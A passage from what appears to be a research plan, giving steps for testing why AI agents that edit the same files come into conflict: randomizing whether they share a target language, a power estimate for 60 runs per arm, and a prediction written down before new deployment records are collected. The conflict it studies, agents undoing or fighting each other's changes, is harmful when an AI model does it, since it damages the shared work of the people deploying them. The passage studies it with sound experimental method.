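3. **Change one factor.** In half of the runs, chosen at random, all the agents receive the same target language. Everything else stays the same, including their access and their ignorance of one another. If incompatible tasks cause the conflict, it should become much rarer. With 60 runs in each half, a fall from 50% to 25% would have about a four-in-five chance of reaching statistical significance. Telling the agents about one another is a different change and needs its own comparison.

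4. **Test a new prediction on fresh records.** Before collecting new deployment records, the researchers write down what they expect to find. If incompatible tasks are to blame, conflicts should be more common among agents with such tasks than among agents that edit the same files just as often but have compatible ones. If agents simply react badly to unexplained changes, the two rates should be similar. In that case, the experiment would have found one way to start a conflict, but not the way most of them start in deployment.
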